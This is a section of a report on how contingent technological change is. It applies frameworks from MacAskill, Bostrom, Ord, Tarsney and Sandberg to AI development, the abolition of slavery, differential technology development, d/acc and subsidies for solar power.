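### Five questions, asked of AI

Much of this dispute is between people answering different questions. The five questions about radio at the start of this report also help sort out the positions on AI.

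| Question | Mechanize's founders | Their critics |
|---|---|---|
| Will anyone build AI that can do every job? | Yes, because it would be too useful to refuse | Drago thinks alternatives might compete with it, and Kulveit that a better-coordinated civilisation could decline it |
| When? | People can hasten or delay it | They mostly agree, but want to use the time differently |
| In what order? | Roughly the same, whatever people choose | Drago thinks defences can come before the dangers they guard against |
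| In which design? | Autonomous agents will beat tools that assist people | Drago wants personal models and powerful systems for narrow tasks |
| Who controls it, and for what? | They expect the wealth to spread widely | Lichkovski and the author of *Water Above the Ocean* think this depends on choices people have yet to make |

The industry's record mostly supports the founders on whether advanced AI would appear at all. Several companies have reached nearly the same point. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* in October that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place on an index of AI capabilities. Google's Gemini 4 Argon tied with another Anthropic model. If any one of these companies closed, the others would continue with models about as good.

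Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, lag closed models by about 4.4 months. On one index in the report, the four best models were closed and the next four were open. If the length of task that closed models can complete doubles every 5.5 months, they can complete tasks about 1.74 times as long as open models can (2^(4.4/5.5)).

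Other measurements give different lags. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the best closed models on 3 December, and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind. Barry put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. On any of these figures, a leading company that stopped alone would probably delay the technology by months rather than decades.

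But short gaps don't show that the developers would each have made the same advances independently. They read the same research, use similar chips and recruit from the same small group of experts. Followers can also copy what works for the leaders. The developers are much more like Bell and Gray, who both started from the telegraph, than like the Aztecs and the Spanish.

The latest example of convergence has the same problem. On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced in a joint statement that each had separately discovered mathematical weaknesses in cryptographic methods that the internet relies on, while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses existed before anyone looked for them, so this was clearly a case of discovery. But the companies don't say whether they found the same weaknesses, and they are withholding their methods and exact timelines, so outsiders can't tell how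 similar the two discoveries were or how close together in time.

The announcement is better evidence that order matters. Replacement standards based on different mathematics already existed, and these weaknesses don't affect them. Both companies promptly told the US government, and they have moved up their own switch to the new standards from several years away to the first half of 2027. The same discovery would have been far more dangerous if nobody had designed a replacement. Someone who believes the weaknesses were bound to be found could still think the earlier work on new standards was extremely valuable.

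Design is harder to judge. *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* (2026) treats the chatbot as one form that AI developers have converged on. It proposes others, such as systems that people don't talk to and modular AI that serves as infrastructure. Some alternatives to chatbots already work well, such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. A company can also fairly easily change how people use a model, because the same model can answer questions in a chat window or work through a task by itself. The kind of neural network is probably harder to change now that chips and software suit it so well.

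Who controls AI has depended more on particular choices. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, with pledges of $1 billion from donors who did not expect a return. In 2019 it set up a profit-making arm to raise money, much as a determinist would have predicted. Yet its founding had lasting effects, because several employees left to start Anthropic. Without OpenAI, there would probably still be advanced AI, but different people might be running the leading companies.

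### The timing of AI and of its effects

Drago thinks choices like these have brought general AI decades closer. Besides OpenAI's founding, he cites Google's decision to publish the transformer, the neural network design behind most of today's language models, when keeping it secret might have been more profitable. He also cites the 2022 release of ChatGPT, which set off the investment boom even though most people at OpenAI did not expect it to succeed.

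Withholding the transformer and ChatGPT probably would not have delayed AI by decades. The transformer built on attention, a technique other researchers had published in 2014, so someone else might have found something similar within a few years. Google and Anthropic already had working chatbots in 2022 that they had not released widely, so another company could have started the boom if OpenAI had kept ChatGPT to itself. Still, a delay of a few years could matter a great deal to people trying to make AI safe, and open publication let many more companies start at once.

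When AI arrives and when it changes society are also separate questions. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect the pace of social change to depend more on people and organisations than on what AI can do. They sort views of AI by how seriously each takes its potential and how seriously it takes the obstacles to its effects. They say technological determinists take the potential seriously but assume that superintelligence will overcome the obstacles. They attribute this assumption to many heads of AI companies and to some of the industry's strongest critics, who see slowing AI's progress as the main way to stay safe.

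Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as an example. Suppose a drug takes four years to discover and six years to test on patients. If AI made discovery ten times faster, the process would still take 6.4 years instead of ten. Even instant discovery would leave the six years of trials. But they argue that people can change how trials work, and they want to know, for instance, what prevents researchers from doing more of the testing on computers.

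In November 2026 the three called AI transformative and expected its abilities to keep improving quickly. Narayanan and Kapoor's earlier statement of the view, *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, counted even electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the label does not mean that AI will be unimportant. The three disagree with the Mechanize founders mainly about how much of the outcome AI's progress determines.

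Their argument is strongest where a hospital, court or regulator has to approve a change. Competition could weaken some of these obstacles, because countries with faster drug trials would get new medicines first. The argument is weakest inside AI companies, which can use AI to speed up their own research without waiting for that kind of approval. Kapoor and colleagues take that possibility seriously and are testing for it. In their first results, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that AI agents had produced. The team plans to repeat the test regularly as the models improve.

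## How contingency enters the value of shaping the far future

Shorter drug trials would help patients as soon as regulators allowed them. They would make a difference to people a thousand years from now only if nobody else would have shortened the trials in the meantime. The philosopher William MacAskill, whose 2022 book *What We Owe the Future* popularized longtermism, and two colleagues worked on a way to quantify this.

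### Significance, persistence and contingency

MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder (2022), in *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework*, start with a feature of the world, such as a technology or an institution, and an event that may change how long it lasts. Let T be how long the feature lasts if the event happens, ΔT the extra time that the event adds, and ΔV the extra value. They then define:

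- significance = ΔV / ΔT, the average value of the extra time
- persistence = T
- contingency = ΔT / T, the event's share of the feature's duration

Multiplying these together cancels T and ΔT, leaving ΔV. Contingency in this narrow sense is the share of the feature's duration that would not have occurred without the event. It is 1 if the feature would never have existed without the event, and 0 if it would have lasted just as long anyway.

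Suppose an inventor introduces a technology that is worth 5 units of value a year and stays in use for 1,000 years. Without her, somebody else would have introduced it 10 years later, and it would have gone out of use on the same date. Her counterfactual share is 10 years out of 1,000, or 1 per cent, so she adds 5 × 1,000 × 0.01 = 50 units. Now suppose reformers found an institution that is also worth 5 units a year and also lasts 1,000 years, but would otherwise have been absent for 60 per cent of that time. They add 5 × 1,000 × 0.6 = 3,000 units. The reformers do sixty times as much good as the inventor because the institution would have been absent for much longer without them than the technology would have been without her.

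Significance is the average value over only the time that the event adds, which may not be typical of the whole period. MacAskill and his co-authors give the example of a feature that would be worth 1, 2, 4 and 8 in four successive periods. It would have existed in the middle two anyway, so the event adds only the first and last. These are worth 9 in total, or 4.5 each, and multiplying significance (4.5) by persistence (4) and contingency (0.5) also gives 9. An inventor who brings a technology forward adds years at the beginning, when the technology is probably at its crudest, so using its average value over 1,000 years would overstate what she achieved.

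When the outcome is uncertain, multiplying average persistence by average contingency can give the wrong estimate of how much time an action adds. Suppose a campaign is equally likely to create something that lasts 10 years and would not otherwise have existed, or to support something that lasts 1,000 years and would have done so without help. The campaign adds 10 years half of the time, or 5 on average. Multiplying the average persistence of 505 years by the average contingency of one half gives about 250 years instead. MacAskill and colleagues avoid this mistake by calculating contingency as the expected extra time divided by the expected total time, which is about 1 per cent here.

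The formula doesn't work for every kind of improvement. If a reform makes an institution better without making it last longer, ΔT is zero and significance is undefined. For such cases they offer another version, which defines contingency as the event's share of the feature's value rather than of its duration. They present the framework mainly as an aid to thinking, and say that rough estimates can still be useful because some events matter many orders of magnitude more than others.

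### If every important technology arrives eventually

*The Future of Humanity* (Bostrom, 2009) proposes the technological completion conjecture, which holds that if scientific and technological work does not effectively stop, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them.

The conjecture is about capabilities, such as being able to see after dark, not particular devices such as Edison's lamp. It is also compatible with a lot of contingency along the way. Bostrom allows that in a rerun of history the Industrial Revolution might have happened elsewhere, or there might have been only a slow trickle of inventions. He argues that neglecting a capability doesn't keep it out of reach forever. Researchers may get to it by an indirect route, or general progress may make the direct route so easy that a tiny effort is enough.

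The simple model of random discovery earlier in this report gives some support to Bostrom's conjecture. The model's researchers missed more than a third of the 1,000 ideas, but ten times as many researchers would probably miss none. Harder ideas would take longer, and Bostrom accepts that the conjecture would be false if some possible technology were too difficult to develop even with unlimited effort. It would also be false if people could develop some important capability but never did. But because the conjecture has no deadline, no amount of restraint so far could refute it.

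If Bostrom is right, people who speed up a technology can take credit only for the time they save. The inventor in the example adds 50 units whether the technology stays in use for a thousand years or a million, because her share falls from 1 per cent to 0.001 per cent. If the reformers' share stays at 60 per cent, their contribution grows from 3,000 units to 3 million. So the longer the future is, the less speeding up a technology matters compared with making a change that would otherwise never have happened.

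The conjecture also leaves much undecided. Bostrom says that the results of having all these capabilities may depend on the order in which they arrive, the laws and culture around them, people's choices, and chance. People may also have a capability and not use it. Order is especially important because a short gap between two capabilities can have permanent effects. Suppose people will eventually learn both to engineer a deadly virus and to stop one. Bringing both forward by ten years may change little in the long run. But if the virus comes ten years before the defence, a bad enough epidemic in that decade could end civilisation.

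MacAskill agrees that technology is not very contingent in the long run. In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Will MacAskill*, he considers Norman Borlaug, the crop scientist sometimes credited with saving a billion lives. MacAskill thinks others would soon have made similar advances, so Borlaug perhaps saved tens of millions, which is still extraordinary. More generally, he argues that if only one of a thousand societies is growing, it will eventually make up almost the whole world economy. He thinks societies face much less pressure to adopt the same moral values, and that good arguments are only a weak force.

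This is plausible, but competition affects values too. For instance, a society that keeps half its adults out of most jobs will be poorer than one that doesn't. So we would expect values to be most contingent where they make little difference to wealth or military power. Slavery is a harder test, because so many people made money from it.

### Would slavery have ended anyway?

In 1787 a small group in London began campaigning against the British slave trade. Parliament banned the trade in 1807 and slavery in 1833, and the navy spent decades suppressing other countries' slave trades. MacAskill argues that none of this was inevitable and that slavery might have continued without the people who fought it.

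The main alternative explanation has been economic. In 1944 the historian Eric Williams argued that Britain gave up slavery because its West Indian colonies were becoming less profitable and free-market ideas were spreading. Wyman-McCarthy (2023), in *Antislavery in What We Owe the Future*, reports that research in the 1970s disproved the claim about profits, since the Atlantic slave economy remained lucrative well into the nineteenth century. Williams's claim about ideas has held up better. Falling profits therefore don't explain abolition, although other broad forces could still have made it likely.

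MacAskill relies heavily on the historian Christopher Leslie Brown, whose 2006 book *Moral Capital* calls the origins of British abolitionism "deeply contingent". Many Britons already thought slavery was wrong but did nothing about it. Brown thinks the American Revolution changed this by making slavery a political issue, as each side blamed the other for it. Wyman-McCarthy points out that Brown stresses the contingency of the moment, while MacAskill stresses the choices of activists. The difference matters to anyone who hopes to imitate the abolitionists, because equally determined campaigners a generation earlier might have failed.

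Brown is more cautious about the antislavery movement's final result than about its origins. In *Making Sense of Moral Change*, an interview with Asterisk, he denies that today's worldwide consensus against slavery was inevitable, but he also doesn't call it "unlikely or highly contingent". He thinks slavery could have lasted well into the twentieth century, and that no country abolished it independently of Britain's example or force. Haiti is an exception to that last claim. Enslaved people there began a revolt in 1791 and had won their freedom and an independent state by 1804, three years before Britain banned even the slave trade.

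80,000 Hours sees a clue that abolition was contingent in its history: slavery was fundamental to many civilisations, but a lasting campaign to ban it started only once. This argument has the same weakness as the one from the single Industrial Revolution. Britain was soon using its navy against other countries' slave trades, so it is hard to know whether those countries would have started lasting campaigns independently. The thousands of years without a successful movement are better evidence that abolition was not bound to come quickly. But eighteenth-century Europe had cheap print and new ideas about rights, so a successful movement may have been much more likely there than in ancient Rome.

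In his review *William MacAskill, What We Owe The Future*, Plant (2023) finds it hard to believe that slavery would never have ended. He notes that in other rights movements many people had the same ideas at around the same time, which suggests that such changes are contingent on a scale of decades. He argues that even if the abolitionists ended slavery 300 years early, that would be a magnificent achievement but little evidence about whether people can influence the next million years. In the SPC framework, 300 years out of a million is a counterfactual share of 0.03 per cent.

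MacAskill could reply that an average matters more than a best guess. If there was a 1 per cent chance that slavery would otherwise have lasted the whole million years, that alone would add 10,000 expected years to the abolitionists' achievement, far more than Plant's 300. Whether abolition was a great success by longtermist standards therefore depends mostly on how likely slavery was to become permanent, and historians have no good way to estimate that.

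Hyde (2023), in *The Problem with Longtermism*, complains that MacAskill has no explanation of why moral progress happens, so he cannot rule out that values follow a fixed course of their own. This is a fair criticism of any argument that goes straight from "values changed" to "values could have gone another way". It has less force against Brown, who has evidence that the movement depended on a particular war. (*What We Owe the Past*, an essay in the journal Logos, makes almost the opposite complaint, that MacAskill's own view of history is determinist.)

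### Changing the destination or arriving sooner

Abolition is a change in one institution. To compare changes to the future as a whole, the philosopher Toby Ord, in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, imagines a graph of the value of humanity at each moment in time. The area under the curve is the total value of the future. Ord describes four simple ways to alter the curve.

An advancement moves the whole curve earlier. A speed-up compresses it, so that people achieve in 100 years what would have taken 101. A gain raises the curve by a fixed amount, and an enhancement raises it by a fixed percentage. The table applies his formulas to an invented future in which humanity is worth 1 unit a year now, 10 in its final year and 8 on average.

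| Change | Ord's formula | Value if humanity lasts 10,000 years | Value if it lasts a million years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advancement of 10 years, same end date | (final − present) × years advanced | 90 | 90 |
| Advancement of 10 years, end comes 10 years sooner | −present × years advanced | −10 | −10 |
| Speed-up of 1%, same end date | (final − average) × (1 − 1/1.01) × duration | 198 | About 19,800 |
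| Speed-up of 1%, end comes sooner | −average × (1 − 1/1.01) × duration | −792 | About −79,200 |
| Gain of 0.1 units a year | gain × duration | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| Enhancement of 1% | 1% × average × duration | 800 | 80,000 |

A ten-year advancement puts humanity ten years ahead of schedule for the rest of its existence, but it is worth no more in a long future than in a short one. Its only net effect is to replace ten years at today's level with ten years at the final level. If humanity also ends ten years sooner, it loses ten years and gains nothing.

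Ord's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* compares this to skipping a good early track on an album that keeps improving, so the listener reaches the best songs sooner but hears one song fewer. If humanity lasts until the sun burns out, the end date is fixed and advancing progress is good. If some future invention is going to destroy humanity, reaching every invention sooner also brings the end sooner. Nobody knows which is more likely. But if the final years will be ten times as good as the present ones, as in the table, a 10 per cent chance of a fixed end date is enough for the expected gain to equal the expected loss (0.1 × 9 = 0.9 × 1).

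Bringing progress forward could also have lasting value if it got humanity through a dangerous period faster. The 10,000-year future in the table has 80,000 units at stake. If each year of the dangerous period carries a 0.1 per cent risk of extinction, avoiding one year of it is worth about 80 units, against the 1 unit lost by skipping that year. This argument works only if the risk depends on how long the period lasts. If the danger comes from inventing a particular machine, people run the same risk whenever they invent it. Ord adds that natural dangers such as asteroids are too rare to strengthen the argument much, while technology seems to have created larger dangers.

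The other possibility is to advance some kinds of progress and not others. Better values might have permanent effects if they arrived before something entrenched worse ones, and protective technologies might prevent a disaster if they came first. These are trajectory changes, since they affect where humanity ends up and not just how soon it gets there.

Ord asks of every supposedly permanent improvement why it would not have happened eventually anyway. If somebody else would have produced the same speed-up later, it was only an advancement. He thinks this is probably true of agriculture, given how many times people invented it, but finds the Industrial Revolution less clear. A scientific discovery is usually not a lasting gain either, because another scientist would have made it later. Saving something irreplaceable can be a lasting gain, because nobody can save it once it is lost.

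Preventing human extinction has the same advantage. Raising the chance of survival by 1 per cent, for example from 80 to 80.8 per cent, is worth as much as a 1 per cent enhancement. Ord estimates that in a future of a million years, advancing all progress by a year would be roughly as valuable as improving the chance of survival by one part in a million. He thinks improving the chance of survival by that much would be much easier. But these large values assume that humanity, once saved, will have a long future, and another disaster could end it soon afterwards.

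### Effects that wash out

In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney examines what happens when later events undo an improvement. He considers attempts to move the world into a lasting better state when it would otherwise have remained in a worse one. Such an attempt succeeds over the long term only if the better state does not collapse and the worse one would not have improved by itself.

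In his model, the difference lasts until an event puts the world into the same state regardless of what people did earlier. If such events happen at a constant yearly rate r, the chance that the difference lasts t years is e^(−rt), and its expected duration is 1/r. With a 1 per cent yearly chance of such an event, the expected duration is 100 years. The difference has a 37 per cent chance of lasting a century and about a 1 in 22,000 chance of lasting a thousand years.

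For an institution worth 5 units a year, this gives a benefit of about 500 units, however long humanity survives. The benefit would be just as limited if the institution could never collapse but there was a 1 per cent chance each year that other people would have founded it anyway. The founders would still have made a difference for only 100 years on average.

Tarsney then compares spending $1 million on public health programmes in poor countries, which would provide about 10,000 extra years of healthy life, with spending it on reducing the risk of human extinction. He assumes, very pessimistically, that if everyone on Earth worked only on reducing this risk for a thousand years, humanity's chance of surviving that long would rise by just one percentage point. That effort would take 10 million billion hours of work, and $1 million buys about 20,000 of them, so the money raises the chance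 of survival by about 2 in 100 trillion.

On these figures, if humanity stayed on Earth with a population of 10 billion, it would have to survive another 50 million years on average for the extinction work to do more good. If the money were a thousand times as effective, which is possible because Tarsney's assumptions are deliberately pessimistic, 50,000 years would be enough. If people settled other stars, the population could become so large that a far shorter expected survival time would be enough.

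He concludes that longtermism holds up well for someone who simply maximises expected value, but that the result may depend on tiny probabilities of enormous value. This can happen when r, the rate at which later events undo a change, is uncertain. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that r is 1 per cent a year and a 10 per cent chance that it is one in a million a year. The expected duration is 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 1,000,000, or 100,090 years, and nearly all of it comes from the unlikely case. The expected value therefore depends heavily on whether anything, such as permanent control by one group, could make a change last that long.

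Hyde objects to this whole way of calculating, arguing that the SPC framework is a simplified version of the "felicific calculus" and inherits its problems. The felicific calculus is an old utilitarian method of adding up pleasures by features such as their intensity, duration and certainty. One problem is that values such as liberty and equality may not be measurable in the same units. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants a single total, and the framework doesn't solve it. But Hyde also misreads contingency as a measure of certainty, when a technology that is certain to arrive has very low contingency.

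Hyde's point about repetition is more useful. If a measure works for a hundred years, the next generation can adopt it again, so its benefits don't have to last a million years for it to be worth taking. This is true of vaccination, for example. The point doesn't apply to extinction, because there would be no next generation to try again.

Hyde also argues that the million-year view leads to absurdity. A dollar earning 3 per cent interest would grow to almost $7 trillion in a thousand years, and in a million years to a number with more than 12,000 digits, which no bank could pay. The example shows that nobody should assume a steady growth rate over a million years, and it gives some reason to doubt Tarsney's constant rate too. But it doesn't show that nothing lasts, and Hyde accepts that people have irreversibly driven species to extinction.

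### Power to change things and knowledge of the result

The British abolitionists could not foresee much of what they achieved. According to Brown, they expected that ending the slave trade would lead to a steady decline in slavery itself, but it did not. Their worldwide influence came after 1815, when Napoleon's defeat left Britain the most powerful country in the world, which nobody organising petitions in 1787 could have counted on. If history was as open as MacAskill thinks, the campaign mattered enormously, but the same openness made its results hard to predict.

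To improve the far future, people need to be able to change it and to tell which way their actions are likely to change it. Suppose there are two possible outcomes, one better than the other by 100 units. If history will reach the same outcome whatever people do, an action is worth nothing. If history is so sensitive that any action can flip the outcome, but nobody can tell in which direction, an action is also worth nothing on average, because it is as likely to do harm as good. An action that raises the chance of the better outcome from 50 to 60 per cent is worth 10 units.

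The SPC framework can account for the unforeseeable effects of small events if people calculate contingency from expected durations. A stranger who delays a future dictator's parents by a minute may determine the course of a century, but nobody could have foreseen it, so the expected counterfactual share is zero. Brown believes that such effects occur. He thinks that if Thomas Clarkson, one of the leading abolitionists, had died of smallpox at six, Britain might still have had an antislavery movement, but a different one. He also warns that counterfactuals are tricky, and that historians are better at explaining the past than at predicting the future.

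Tarsney cites the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who found that the accuracy of experts' political predictions declined towards chance about five years ahead. The predictions were still better than chance, but no comparable evidence exists for predictions over centuries. Tarsney thinks the main obstacle to shaping the far future is ignorance rather than lack of power. Someone who knew the chances of every outcome could write a book of instructions for people in key positions, with enough new theorems and accurate predictions to persuade them to follow it.

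Bostrom points out that predictions don't always get worse for times further in the future. It may be hard to say where a traveller will be after one hour, but easy to say that she will have reached her destination after five. Her arrival is predictable because she will get there by one road or another, so blocking a road makes little difference. If the completion conjecture is true, technological capabilities are similar. We can foresee some of them far in advance because they will be developed by one route or another, which also means that we can't do much about whether they arrive.

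The best opportunities are therefore choices that are still open, will later become hard to reverse, and have one clearly better option. In Arthur's model of competing designs, early adopters have a lot of influence and know which design they are helping, but they may not know which would be better after a hundred adoptions. With extinction, the outcome to avoid is much clearer, though people can still disagree about which actions make it less likely.

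MacAskill accepts that someone in 1500 who wanted to improve life today would have had little idea what to do. According to Plant, MacAskill's answer is to prepare as explorers do before an expedition, by doing things that seem useful in many situations, such as preventing wars and preparing for pandemics. Plant replies that people already have good reasons to do these things, so longtermism may change few priorities. It could still change how much people spend on guarding against the worst cases. A pandemic that kills 99 per cent of people is almost as terrible for those alive at the time as one that kills everybody, but humanity could recover only from the first.

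## Strategies for steering technology

People who want to guard against pandemics could try to steer biotechnology in several ways. They could fund vaccines and air filters so that they are ready before anyone can engineer a deadly virus. They could press laboratories to stop making viruses more infectious. They could favour some designs over others, for instance by avoiding vaccines that spread from animal to animal. Or they could leave the technology alone and strengthen the health agencies and laws that will have to deal with it.

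These strategies make different assumptions about what is contingent.

| Strategy | Which of the five questions it tries to change | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the order of arrival | Order | People can speed up one technology without speeding up the other just as much |
| Slowing or stopping a technology | When, or whether at all | Nearly everyone who could develop it will hold back |
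| Choosing among designs | Design | More than one design can survive competition |
| Shaping institutions and values | Who controls it, and for what | Technology leaves laws and values some room to differ |

A permanent ban relies on the strongest assumptions, much stronger than those needed to change the order in which technologies are developed. The history of technological restraint gives little reason to expect a permanent ban to hold for a technology that makes its users richer every year.

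### Putting protection first

Sandberg's *Differential Technology Development* traces the idea to the followers of Mo Zi in ancient China, who tried to talk rulers out of attacking their neighbours. They also taught cities under attack how to defend themselves, hoping to make aggressive war impractical.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed the modern version in *Existential Risks* (2002). He thought a feasible technology with large commercial potential probably couldn't be prevented, because the world has many independent powers and limited surveillance. A ban that is sometimes broken may be good enough for chemicals that damage the ozone layer, but if the ban is on tiny machines that copy themselves in the wild, a single breach could end humanity. However, people have some influence over how fast different technologies develop, and perhaps over their order. Bostrom therefore recommended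 differential technological development, which means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones so that the protective ones arrive first.

Suppose that an attack becomes possible ten years before the defence against it, and that each year in between carries a 2 per cent risk of catastrophe. The risk over the whole gap is about 18 per cent. If people delay the attack technology by four years and bring the defence forward by four, both technologies still arrive, but the gap shrinks to two years and the risk to about 4 per cent.

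This is why Bostrom (2019) considers the strategy compatible with plausible forms of technological determinism. He adds that a delay may give society time to become better able to handle a dangerous invention before it arrives. But the strategy doesn't solve the problem if defence is much harder than attack, or if attackers keep the advantage even when both technologies are mature. In the example, if the defence never came, the risk would reach 64 per cent after fifty years.

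Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, identified three classes of technology worth advancing. One of their co-authors is Allan Dafoe, whose theory of military and economic competition is among the more careful defences of determinism, so he evidently sees no conflict either. Anders Sandberg, another co-author, gives examples of each class:

- Safety technologies modify the dangerous technology itself. In the 1960s the United States began adding coded locks to its nuclear weapons to prevent misuse. (The military resented them, and may have set some of the codes to zeros.)
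- Defensive technologies reduce the harm without changing the basic technology, as seat belts and airbags do for cars.
- Substitute technologies provide the same benefit with less risk, as clean energy does for fossil fuels.

People can use these strategies only if they can recognise which technologies reduce risk and change their timing. Sandbrink and his co-authors conclude that both are sometimes possible. Sandberg thinks the chances are best when the protective technology acts directly on the problem and builds on something that already works. He also thinks unglamorous work is promising, because a little extra money may achieve a lot there.

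Developing protective technology has another advantage over banning dangerous technology. A single developer can defeat a ban by ignoring it, whereas a protective technology needs only one willing funder. If ten funders each have an independent 20 per cent chance of supporting a useful project, the chance that at least one does is 89 per cent.

Sandberg argues that the order of inventions has often been contingent. He sees no strong reason why vaccines had to come after long sea voyages, and notes that people in China were inoculating against smallpox by 1549 and perhaps centuries earlier. He thinks earlier vaccines would have prevented massive pandemics in the Americas. Vaccines could plausibly have come first, but he may be too optimistic about their effect, because conquerors might not have shared them and smallpox was only one of the diseases they brought.

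The encryption standards that Anthropic and OpenAI are hurrying to adopt are a more recent example. Cryptographers designed them to resist quantum computers, but they have turned out to be useful against AI too. A defence can evidently be worth having even when its designers were wrong about the source of the danger.

### Defence without a central protector

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, calls his version of this strategy d/acc. According to Fortune (2023), he wrote his first essay on the subject, "My techno-optimism", in response to Marc Andreessen's manifesto. In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) explains that the "d" stands for "decentralized", "democratic", "differential" and "defensive". He wants technologies that favour defence over attack and don't require people to hand more power to a central authority.

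Buterin thinks these aims support each other. Where attack is easy, people live in constant danger until somebody strong enough to protect them takes charge, perhaps permanently. Free societies are more likely to survive where defence is easy, as in mountainous Switzerland.

He imagines a pandemic in 2042 that disappears within two months. Buildings already filter their air, and pocket testers detect the virus. About 60 per cent of people wear a mask when the tester beeps and stay at home if they are infected. As a rough illustration, suppose each infected person would normally infect three others and filters cut that to 1.5. If 60 per cent of people then reduce their own transmission by two thirds, the average falls to 0.9, and the outbreak shrinks without any city lockdowns.

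Buterin found AI safety researchers' criticism that there may not be time the most compelling. Air filters could take decades to spread, but superintelligence might be only a few years away. Of the two fallbacks he offers, he prefers legal liability for the harm that AI does. He would place it especially on users, since this would reward companies for building tools that stay under their users' control. He would also consider making the owners of hacked equipment liable, to give them a reason to secure it.

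If that were not enough, he would support a "soft pause" that cuts the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies signed a permit every week. The permit would cover every chip or none, so nobody could use it to switch off one rival.

The delay this would cause depends partly on how fast computing power had been growing. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse 2025) reports that the computing power used in leading training runs had grown about 4.5 times a year since 2010. At that rate, a 90 per cent cut in computing power would return training runs to their size about eighteen months earlier, and a 99 per cent cut would set them back about three years. Developers could offset some of the loss by concentrating their remaining chips on fewer projects, and they would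 still have the better methods they had learned in the meantime.

### Solar power as a test

Solar power is the best peacetime example of people deliberately speeding up the development of a substitute technology. The atomic bomb and the Moon landings also came sooner because governments pushed, but Sandberg considers them bad models, since each took a noticeable part of a superpower's budget during a contest with a rival.

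Engineers at Bell Labs demonstrated a practical silicon solar cell in 1954. For a long time, solar panels made sense mainly where other power was unavailable, such as on satellites. Adjusted for inflation, panels cost more than $100 per watt of capacity in the mid-1970s and less than 40 cents by 2019.

Governments paid for much of the growth in between. Japan began subsidising solar panels for homes in 1994. A German law of 2000 let owners of new panels sell their electricity for twenty years at about 50 euro cents per kilowatt-hour, several times the market price. Other customers covered the difference through their bills. Chinese manufacturers then built large factories with help from their own government, partly to supply Germany.

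Subsidies can have a lasting effect on prices because of the learning curve. Sandberg reports that the price of solar panels drops by about 20 per cent every time the total volume ever shipped doubles, so after ten doublings, or roughly a thousandfold increase, the price is about 11 per cent of what it was. Subsidies increase sales, which lowers the price and increases sales again.

To illustrate how much difference this could make, suppose the total volume doubles every two years with subsidies and every five years without them. After twenty years, the subsidised panels cost 11 per cent of the original price and the unsubsidised ones cost 41 per cent. The unsubsidised panels also reach 11 per cent, but thirty years later.

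That calculation assumes that making more panels makes them cheaper. But some of the fall in price might have come from general progress, such as better ways of processing silicon for computer chips, and lower prices also increase sales. These explanations are hard to separate because, when sales grow at a steady rate, a price that falls with cumulative production looks the same as one that falls with time.

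Wartime production can help avoid this problem, since armies order more tanks because of the war, not because tanks have become cheaper. In 2022 François Lafond, Diana Greenwald and Doyne Farmer studied American military production in the Second World War and attributed the fall in costs about equally to experience and to a trend that would have happened anyway. If the same were true of the subsidised panels in the example, doing without subsidies would delay the 11 per cent price by about nine years instead of thirty.

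Goksin Kavlak, James McNerney and Jessika Trancik studied why solar costs fell between 1980 and 2012. They found that public and private research contributed most, with economies of scale nearly as important after 2001. They also found that policies that enlarged the market played a key role, because a larger market gave companies a reason to do research and build bigger factories. So policy probably caused a large part of the fall, though it is much harder to say whether it made the fall happen ten years sooner or thirty.

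Bringing a technology forward by even ten years could matter for a very long time. It usually makes little difference on a scale of a thousand years, but some of the carbon dioxide from burning fossil fuels stays in the air for longer than that. If getting cheap solar power sooner means that people never burn some coal they otherwise would have, the benefit continues long after solar power would have become cheap anyway.

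Drago uses renewable energy as the model for steering AI, an encouraging but imperfect comparison. People buy cheap solar panels even if they don't care about the climate, but they have no similar reason to want a safety feature that makes an AI system slower. Climate change has also been gradual enough to give governments decades to support a substitute for fossil fuels, and Drago recognises that AI may allow less time. He argues that companies have the most reason to build tools for workers while ordinary people still earn enough to buy them, so the market for these tools could weaken as automation spreads.

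### When to intervene

In his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*, David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. People can easily change a technology when it is new, but they don't yet know what it will do. By the time they know, the technology is so established that changing it is slow and expensive.

Sandberg gives an example of how hard it is to foresee a technology's uses early on. In the 1960s the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev worked on surfaces that don't reflect radar. His superiors told him this had no significant military value, and the censors let him publish. American engineers translated his book and used it to develop the stealth bomber.

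Arthur's model illustrates the later half, since the subsidy needed grows with the leading design's advantage. The table below combines the two halves in an invented example where steering a whole technology the right way gains 100 units and steering it the wrong way loses 100.

| When people act | Chance of picking the right direction | Share of the technology they can still change | Average gain |
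|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 50% | 100% | 0 |
| After 10 years | 70% | 60% | 24 |
| After 20 years | 90% | 10% | 8 |

Here the best time to act is midway through a technology's development, when people know something about its effects and can still change a good deal. They can also try to foresee more early on, or to keep the technology changeable for longer. Sandberg thinks foresight is easier when the danger comes from a defining feature of the technology, when the technology improves in small steps, or when it spreads slowly. For example, physicists could tell that a nuclear bomb would be far more destructive than ordinary explosives long before they built one. Governments can help keep a technology changeable by supporting several designs or giving rules an expiry date.

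Early rules can easily target the wrong thing. Buterin gives the example of SB 1047, a proposed California law that would have applied to AI models costing more than $100 million to train. Soon afterwards, the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a very good model for a reported $6 million, and developers began using more of their computing power to run models than to train them. *Responsibility and Regulation* (2024) describes the opposite failure, in which governments act only after the harm has appeared.

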